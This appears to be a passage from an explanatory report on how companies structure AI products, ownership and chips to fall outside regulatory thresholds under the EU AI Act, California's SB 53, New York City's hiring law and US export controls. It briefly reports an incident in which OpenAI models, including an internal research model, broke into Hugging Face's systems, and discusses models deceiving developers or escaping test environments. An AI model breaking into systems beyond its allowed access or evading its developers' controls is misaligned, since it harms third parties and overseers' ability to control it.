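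The Act now requires the employer to document and assess software that it can't inspect, and the employer probably doesn't know it has these duties. The software company, as the original provider, would normally have to help, but Article 25 releases it if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

The reseller's marketing can make it the provider, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional and sales materials. If the reseller's brochure suggests using the system to rank applicants, for example, the reseller has changed that purpose. A regulator investigating such a chain would therefore want the sales presentations as well as the contracts.

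CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the duty to cooperate can also apply to suppliers that are not themselves involved in high-risk uses, and calls for clearer limits. The Commission plans guidelines on both substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, has applied since July 27, 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). CERRE gives late 2027 or 2028 as the new starting dates for the high-risk rules, so companies have time to prepare. No cases yet show how regulators will treat a chain like this one.

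### Keeping a model out of the EU

The importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, so no company can be the importer of a model that isn't part of a system. This raises the question of who is responsible when a developer stays out of the EU and another company brings its model in.

According to Freshfields, the Commission generally treats a developer as the provider of a model when it supplies the model to a company outside the EU that then builds it into a system and sells the system in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, the Commission treats that company as the provider instead.

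Suppose an American developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and forbids its use in the EU. A Dutch company gets access through its American subsidiary and builds the model into accounting software that it sells in Europe. The Dutch company is now the provider of a systemic-risk model, with all of a provider's duties, although it may never have seen the weights or the training data. If the developer had not forbidden use in the EU, it would have had those duties instead.

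If the exclusion keeps the model out of Europe, it isn't arbitrage, because Europeans lose the product along with the risk. It becomes arbitrage if the developer still earns money from European use through intermediaries. The Commission could then argue that the developer never "clearly" excluded the EU. Invoices and usage records would be good evidence, especially if the model runs on the developer's own servers and the developer can see how much traffic comes from Europe.

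Running the whole system abroad doesn't avoid the Act either, because the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output there. This provision applies to AI systems and doesn't by itself impose the separate duties for general-purpose models.

A developer with no European business might ignore the rules. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for doing so. Redrafting the definition of a provider wouldn't fix this enforcement failure.

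### Models that never leave the company

It is still unsettled whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer has never released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported that in late August the Commission confirmed asking more than 30 providers for information about systemic risks, its first confirmed use of its new powers. In mid-October, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

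The legal commentary published on Huxiu argues that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models may not apply to a company that only uses its model internally. The duties apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's scope provision covers AI systems that a company either markets or "puts into service", which includes its own use, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company markets them.

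Andrš takes the opposite view. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, works through the argument in detail:

1. A company seldom uses a bare model. To get work out of it, the company builds it into a system with access to code, tools and computers.
2. When staff in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service "for own use in the Union".
3. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
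4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has ever had access.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading has an odd result, because the Act would then cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that any business use of a model counts as placing it on the market, but concedes that this would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The Commission's guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, but Freshfields reports that the example covers only internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97, the text that best supports the broad reading, contains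 the same limit.

The outcome then depends on how "essential" is interpreted. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. A company would struggle to argue that a model that writes most of its product code is inessential, but it could more easily argue this about a model used only to test ideas for the next generation.

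### The research exemptions

A company might also describe its internal use as research. The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. On that reading, a general-purpose model that also writes code for products doesn't qualify, because it has more than one purpose. The recitals also distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the company puts the result to use.

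The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. This suggests judging AI research by its scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault would be scientific research. Using a model to improve the efficiency of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

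Neither test is easy to apply. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as Pistillo acknowledges, citing the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made out of curiosity may be used in next year's model. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that companies could avoid the Act by structuring commercial work as research. A company could also keep a model officially "in testing" for months while its engineers used it every day. A regulator could detect this from access logs, but only if it knew that the model existed.

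A company could also give access only to staff outside the EU. On Pistillo's reading, this isn't enough if those staff send the system's output to colleagues in Europe who use it. The company would also have to keep its European staff from using the output, which would be awkward for a laboratory with researchers on both sides of the Atlantic.

| Use of an unreleased model | EU, if only marketed models count | EU, on Pistillo's reading | California, for a large frontier developer |
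|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before anyone uses it for work | Outside | Outside | Incident reports; unclear whether testing is "internal use" |
| Coding tool for staff in the EU | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| The same tool, with staff and output kept outside the EU | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Model built solely for a scientific experiment | Outside | Outside | Covered if above 10^26 operations |

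The broad reading is more convincing for a model that already does a company's work. It is much weaker for a model under test, which the model in the Hugging Face break-in seems to have been. Huxiu describes that model as still in internal testing, and Pistillo accepts that the Act probably exempts testing before internal use. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's wording implies that other models took part. If one of them was already on the market, the duties for that model would apply regardless of the status of the model under test.

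Companies use many models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. A developer of a systemic-risk model has to manage its risks over the model's whole life, including the period before release, so it can't avoid this duty by delaying release. The gap in the rules for internal use matters most for models that a company never intends to sell, such as an unreleased teacher model used to train other models.

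### Internal use in California

SB 53 expressly covers internal use. A large frontier developer's published safety framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another schedule it chooses and reports to the office.

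The wording still leaves the developer some choices. Its framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. The law also doesn't specify which changes to an internal model require a new disclosure between reports. The state receives summaries and not the underlying test data, so it would find it hard to challenge a developer's judgment that internal use was limited.

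Even with express coverage, California might not have learned of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers might meet none of these conditions.

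The U.S. House's FRONTIER bill would probably cover the break-in, because it counts loss of control as an incident even without any injury. An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defined deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act's enforcement provisions would not have applied to a model used only in-house.

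### The open-source exemption

The EU exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. Exempt providers based outside the EU also don't need an authorised representative. All exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

To qualify, Freshfields explains, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires payment above a certain number of users. The licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

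The developer also can't make money from the model. The Commission interprets this broadly:

| Arrangement | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Free for academics, paid for businesses | No |
| Free model with a compulsory support contract | No |
| Available only on a platform that charges users or carries paid advertising | No |
| Free model, with optional paid support | Yes |
| Free model, with an optional paid "advanced version" | Yes |

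The allowance for an advanced version is the most useful to a developer that wants both the exemption and an income, because the developer can publish a basic model and sell a better one made from the same pre-training run. But the Commission regards two versions that share a pre-training run as one model, so it is hard to see how the basic version can be exempt while the paid version is not. A cautious developer would prepare the documentation for the paid version anyway, which removes most of the saving from the exemption.

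Models with systemic risk lose the exemption even if their licence is open. Publishing the weights lets outsiders study a model, which partly makes up for missing documentation. But it doesn't replace the work of evaluating and reducing the model's dangers, and the developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An open licence therefore removes none of the duties for models with systemic risk, and exempts other models only from paperwork. Avoiding that paperwork would persuade few companies to give away a model they could sell.

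The exemption is more useful to a company that wants to publish its model anyway. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that open-source providers declare their own compliance and that regulators cannot verify it. The public licence is easy to check, but the training compute is not.

### The $500 million revenue test

California's $500 million threshold for large frontier developers applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies. All revenue counts, including revenue from businesses unrelated to AI.

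Investment doesn't count as revenue. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing would have only a frontier developer's basic duties to produce transparency reports and incident reports, however large its models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. These basic duties are therefore largely not backed by fines.

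The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day also pose catastrophic risks. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, is meant to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of resources for a company funded mainly by investors.

Basing the definition on the previous calendar year's revenue also creates a delay. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February would not count as large until the following January and could release several models before then. A company just above the limit might also try to move some December sales into January, although accounting rules restrict this.

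### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Customers pay $900 million a year for the model, and the laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on AI development. If the laboratory sells the model directly, it is a large frontier developer under California law.

It could instead license the model to an independent distributor, which sells it to the same customers and pays the laboratory a 30 percent royalty. The laboratory's revenue is then $270 million, so it no longer counts as large. The distributor isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. Neither company has the heavier duties, although the model, its users and the total they pay are unchanged. At that royalty rate, sales could reach about $1.67 billion a year before the laboratory passed the limit.

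The distributor would have to be a real seller that sets prices and bears commercial risk. If it only collected money as the laboratory's agent, normal accounting rules would probably treat the full $900 million as the laboratory's revenue. The distributor would also have to be free of the laboratory's control, or the two would be affiliates. Giving up $630 million in sales is a high price for avoiding a safety framework and some reports, even though the distributor would take over some of the costs. But a developer that already planned to sell through a cloud company might choose contract terms with the test in mind.

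This arrangement would not work under the FRONTIER bill. Over 36 months the licensed laboratory would have $810 million in revenue and $4.5 billion in AI spending, far above the bill's large-developer thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion. The bill also requires a new calculation every month, so moving sales from December to January would achieve little.

| Arrangement, unchanged for three years | California revenue | Large in California? | FRONTIER revenue, 36 months | Large under FRONTIER? |
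|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sells the model itself | $900 million | Yes | $2.7 billion | Yes |
| Independent distributor pays a 30 percent royalty | $270 million | No | $810 million | Yes |
| Independent laboratory with no product and $10 million a year from research contracts | $10 million | No | $30 million | No |
| The same laboratory, owned through a holding company by a firm with $20 billion in revenue | About $20 billion | Yes | About $60 billion | Yes |
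| The same laboratory, owned directly by that firm | About $20 billion | Yes | $30 million, read literally | No, read literally |

The laboratory with no product falls outside both laws. It spends $4.5 billion in three years, well above the federal bill's spending minimum, but the bill's large tier covers only companies that also meet a revenue test. Requiring a company to meet only one of the tests would bring the laboratory in, but would also cover some companies with small budgets and one successful product.

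The last row of the table results from the U.S. House bill's definition of an affiliate. SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly", while the House bill refers only to control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent company is an affiliate of a laboratory it owns through a holding company, but not of one it owns directly. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, and a court might read the definition more sensibly. Congress could fix the definition by adding "directly".

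None of the arrangements in the table reaches the bill's top tier, because the laboratory's $4.5 billion in AI spending is less than half the amount required. The $20 billion owner would change this only if it also spent heavily on AI.

### Spin-offs, joint ventures and minority investors

Ownership can be harder to classify than revenue. If a company with $3 billion in revenue spins off its AI laboratory by distributing the shares to thousands of its own shareholders, and keeps no control, only the laboratory's revenue counts toward California's company-size threshold. But if one founder controls both companies after the split, they are still affiliates and their combined revenue counts.

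SB 53 also doesn't specify when two companies must be affiliated for their revenue to count together. Suppose the parent gives up the laboratory in June. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, when the parent still owned the laboratory. A regulator could count the parent's revenue until the end of December, while the laboratory could argue that this revenue stopped counting in June because the parent was no longer an affiliate.

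SB 53 doesn't define control, which makes it unclear whose revenue counts in a joint venture. Two companies with $3 billion each in revenue might each own half of a laboratory that earns $200 million. The combined revenue would be $6.2 billion if both control the laboratory and $200 million if neither does. Each owner can block the other, which suggests that they share control, but each can also argue that it can't direct the laboratory alone. The shareholders' agreement would matter more than the equal split, particularly if it gave one owner the right to appoint the chief executive or decide the budget.

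An investor that owns 30 percent of a laboratory but has no power to run it isn't an affiliate, even if it supplies most of the laboratory's money and computing power. A technology company could therefore finance a frontier laboratory without its own revenue counting toward the test. It would give up control in return, which is a real change, not just a new label. A regulator would need to check whether contracts for chips, cloud services or exclusive sales had given that control back.

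The EU has a similar problem with company size, though it doesn't use size to decide which general-purpose models the Act covers. Small and medium-sized companies get lighter treatment under some provisions. A text from the Council of the EU proposes extending some of this relief to somewhat larger companies, to ease the transition for those that outgrow small or medium-sized status. This would make the increase in duties less abrupt but create another size limit higher up.

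New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements that cover their ownership, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The filings will help regulators see who owns a large developer, but a company that has arranged its ownership to stay below $500 million won't have to file one. California has no registration system for identifying the developers it covers, as Kwon and Casper note.

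## Describing a product so that it falls outside a category

Some legal categories depend on what a product is for, how much it does by itself, or how closely a person supervises it. A company can change these facts by rewriting a manual or adding an approval step, without changing the software. Whether this works depends largely on whether the regulator accepts the company's description or looks at what the product does.

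### General-purpose and narrow models

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two indicators, 10^23 FLOP and certain kinds of output, but the AI Act's own test is whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a model that meets the indicators can still be too narrow to count, and that in exceptional cases a model below 10^23 FLOP can be general enough.

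Besides speech transcription, the Commission's examples of narrow tasks include filling in missing parts of an image and generating songs from user-supplied lyrics. The provider of such a song generator, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, would therefore have none of the duties for general-purpose models. The most significant of these is probably the duty to have a copyright policy, since the model is likely to have been trained on recorded music.

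To rebut the presumption, the provider has to show that the model can competently perform only a narrow range of tasks. Suppose a developer sells a general language model purely as a transcription service, with an interface that blocks everything else. The model can still write code and answer questions, so it remains general-purpose. The developer would have to remove those abilities, which would change the model itself as well as its label. Test results on tasks outside the claimed specialty would be better evidence than a product description.

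This makes the category hard to escape by relabelling, but a narrow model may still be dangerous. The systemic-risk tier covers only general-purpose models, so a model that was powerful in a single dangerous field could fall outside both tiers, whatever its training compute.

### Intended purpose and high-risk systems

The EU's high-risk category depends more on the provider's own description. The AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of those uses. The provider states that purpose in its documents and marketing.

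The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not yet final, would limit what a provider can achieve with a disclaimer. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The software company in the previous section, which sold a general office assistant and banned high-risk uses, would therefore have to keep its brochures and contracts consistent with that ban.

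Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A tool that scores job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter has to approve every score.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions. The draft guidelines illustrate each.

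| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
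| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The provider makes this assessment itself and doesn't have to show separately that the system is safe. However, the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly and asks whether the system materially influences the decision.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. This rules out almost any tool that ranks job applicants. It can also rule out a tool that checks recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions could qualify under the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal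 characteristics.

Search tools are a harder case, because the Act's recitals list searching as a preparatory task. Suppose a recruiter searches 2,000 CVs for people with five years' experience and gets 300 matches. Software that lists them by date has only searched, but if it puts the "best" matches first and the recruiter reads 20, the ranking has largely determined who gets considered. A provider could describe both products as search. The Commission, in an example about visa files, denies the exemption to software that ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, or that hides some of them. To apply the same test to CVs, an authority would have to examine how the software orders its results.

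A provider might also split the product, with one module extracting facts from CVs and another scoring them. The draft guidelines treat modules that together influence a decision as one system, so the provider can't claim the exemption for the first module alone. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models contain no similar rule for separate models joined by a router.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

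A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened the form, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In the entry, the provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to briefly explain why the system meets it or list the countries where the system is available. National authorities can request the full assessment, though they would first need some reason to pick that system out of the database.

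The amendments also changed the rules for AI in regulated products, where a system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component". Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception lets an authority consider the effects of a lift controller's failure even if its maker describes it as software for shortening waiting times.

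The duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products on August 2, 2028. Until then there will be little evidence of how providers use the exemption.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has applied a similar law to hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

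The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this to mean that the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 34 percent and the others for 33 percent each, the law applies. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law arguably no longer applies, although the software is the same and hardly any hiring decisions would change. The employer would have a weaker case for being exempt if it also used the score alone to reject applicants before the interview.

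For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of the law, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

These low figures don't measure avoidance. If the students found no audit, the employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. It may also have posted an audit that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate the share that comply. The sample was also mostly employers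 that hire Cornell University graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs.

The employers' replies give some evidence that they used their discretion. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers said on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law could still cover them under the other two parts of its definition. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which isn't arbitrage because it is a real change in how the employer hires there.

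There is also evidence of plain non-compliance. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Publishing a bad result could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day. Only nine of the 386 comparisons in the published audits showed a ratio of selection rates below 0.8, the level American regulators commonly treat as a warning sign. The auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level.

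The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

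The Comptroller's findings make undetected violations a more plausible explanation for some of the missing audits, but they don't show how many employers had arranged their hiring to stay outside the definition. To find out, the city would have to see how each employer weighs the software's output. It could learn this from the interviews and tool demonstrations it has agreed to use where appropriate.

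### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

Companies have made similar arguments about human involvement in driving. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel. Uber did not have the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. State law defined autonomous technology as technology capable of driving a vehicle without a person actively controlling or monitoring it.

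Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving programme, argued that the cars did not meet this definition because someone had to monitor them constantly. He compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued permits to twenty other companies, disagreed. Its testing rules already required a driver in the car, so hardly any test vehicle would have needed a permit under Uber's interpretation.

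The permit cost only $150, but holders had to report crashes and file a yearly account of "disengagements", times when the driver had to take over from the software. After a week, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's legal argument in California had depended on constant human monitoring, which the operator in Arizona was not providing.

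### Tesla's driver-assistance classification

Tesla has had more success with its version of the argument. The engineering association SAE International classifies driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout. From Level 3 up, the software drives while it is switched on. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3.

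In letters to the DMV in 2020 and 2021, Tesla's lawyers classified the company's Full Self-Driving software as Level 2. They argued that the software could not recognise or respond to every situation on the road, so the driver had to stay attentive and ready to take over. Under this classification, Tesla could let customers use the software on public roads without a testing permit, and did not have to report their disengagements. The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering the matter.

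The classification makes less difference to federal crash reporting. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or more automated systems. The requirements for Level 2 are lighter, and the agency relaxed them further in June 2025. For instance, manufacturers no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 system if its only reportable consequence is that a car was towed.

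Tesla's marketing gave a different impression from its letters. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the company had misled consumers with the name "Autopilot" and its earlier descriptions of Full Self-Driving. Tesla had argued that it always told drivers to supervise the software and that the DMV had known about the names for years. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had corrected its marketing and would avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales licence. The decision did not reclassify the software, which Tesla now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

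Tesla's taxi services show that closely related software can fall into different categories depending on whether someone is in the driver's seat. In 2025, Tesla started a service in the San Francisco area with employees in the driver's seat, using Full Self-Driving as driver assistance under an ordinary charter permit. In Austin, Texas, it used closely related software with no one in the driver's seat and reported crashes to the federal agency as those of an automated vehicle.

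Tesla's classification is defensible as long as its drivers really have to supervise. But the SAE level depends on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver, not on how often the driver has to intervene. Tesla could therefore improve the software until drivers rarely needed to take over, and the system would still be Level 2 as long as the company required them to watch the road.

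## AI chips designed to fit export limits

AI chips are the clearest documented case of a company designing products to fit an AI threshold. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has defined them mostly by figures on a chip's specification sheet. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly responded by designing versions for China that fall just below the limits.

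### The 2022 rule and the first export chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set two limits. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

- chip-to-chip bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the total rate at which it can exchange data with chips other than memory
- a score of 4,800, calculated as its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on

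Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying each speed by the bit length puts all speeds on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a bandwidth of 600 GB/s, so it only just reached both limits. Bandwidth matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so it did not cover gaming cards, which are fast but lack high-bandwidth links to other chips.

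To comply, Nvidia had to reduce only its chips' bandwidth. The A800, its first chip for China, had the A100's computing speed but a bandwidth of 400 GB/s. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with the bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Its computing score of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit, but the rule allowed this as long as the bandwidth was below 600 GB/s. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes both chips as basically identical to the originals apart from these cuts. The H800 was also slower at calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers seldom use.

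Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule. It could start work before the rule came out because the government had sent it a letter in August that restricted the A100 and H100 and described roughly the same limits. The company said, correctly under the rule's wording, that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

### The 2023 amendments

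Officials thought the new chips defeated the purpose of the rule. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) amended it a year later, it explained that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. In the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of shutting off "pathways to evade our restrictions", although selling the A800 and H800 had been lawful.

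The amended rule dropped the bandwidth test. It kept the 4,800 limit, renamed the score "total processing performance" (TPP), and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density test stops a company from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A100 has an area of 826 mm², which gives a density of 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have had a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density, so it would still have needed a licence under the second row of this table.

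| TPP | Performance density | Data-center chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the government, which has 25 days to require a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same notice |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt below 4,800, whatever their density. Above 4,800, the exporter has to give notice.

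### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

Details of three new Nvidia chips for China appeared within weeks. The most important was the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so this is 74 trillion such pairs:

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's performance score is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 mm², the same as the H100's, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia could therefore export it without a licence or a notice to the government. An equally fast chip smaller than 740 mm² would have had a density above 3.2, and Nvidia would have had to notify the government. Nvidia avoided this by using a large chip and restricting its speed.

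Nvidia also made a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China. The RTX 4090D, released at the end of December 2023, has 11 percent fewer processing cores than the original and a TPP of about 4,700, down from about 5,285. Its density of 7.7 would have required a licence if it were a data-center chip, so it depended on the exemption for other products. Nvidia said it had designed the card to comply fully with the controls and had consulted the US government while developing it.

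| Chip | Bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | No dedicated link | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | No dedicated link | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | No dedicated link | About 4,700 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 |

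The last four chips are each within 4 percent of a different limit. Economists call such a cluster on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching" and treat it as a sign of avoidance. Avoidance is almost certainly the cause here, since Nvidia made these versions for the Chinese market. The H20 also had the H100's full 900 GB/s of bandwidth, because the amended rule no longer limited bandwidth.

In December 2023, Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip still let China do AI, she would put export controls on it the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

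### What the compliant chips could do

The H800's best-known user is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models.

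DeepSeek's engineers had to economise on communication between chips. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Some of this would have made sense on H100s too, because the connections between servers were also a bottleneck. But the reduced bandwidth didn't prevent the company from training a strong model.

The H20 was a much weaker chip for training, with 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, notes that it was still suitable for inference. For one common kind of inference it was actually better than the H100. To write each token, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, so when it serves one user at a time, its memory usually limits its speed. The H20 could read 4 terabytes per second and the H100 3.35. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored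 in 8-bit numbers, which takes up 70 gigabytes, the maximum speeds are:

- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second

The H100 outperforms the H20 when a chip processes long prompts or serves many users at once, because computing speed then matters more. But reasoning models, which became popular while the H20 was on sale, write very long answers, which suits the H20. According to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips but reportedly ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models.

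This makes the H20 a less clear case of arbitrage than the A800 or H800. Nvidia gave up most of the chip's value for training, the use the bureau had mainly tried to restrict, but kept its value for inference, which the rule didn't measure.

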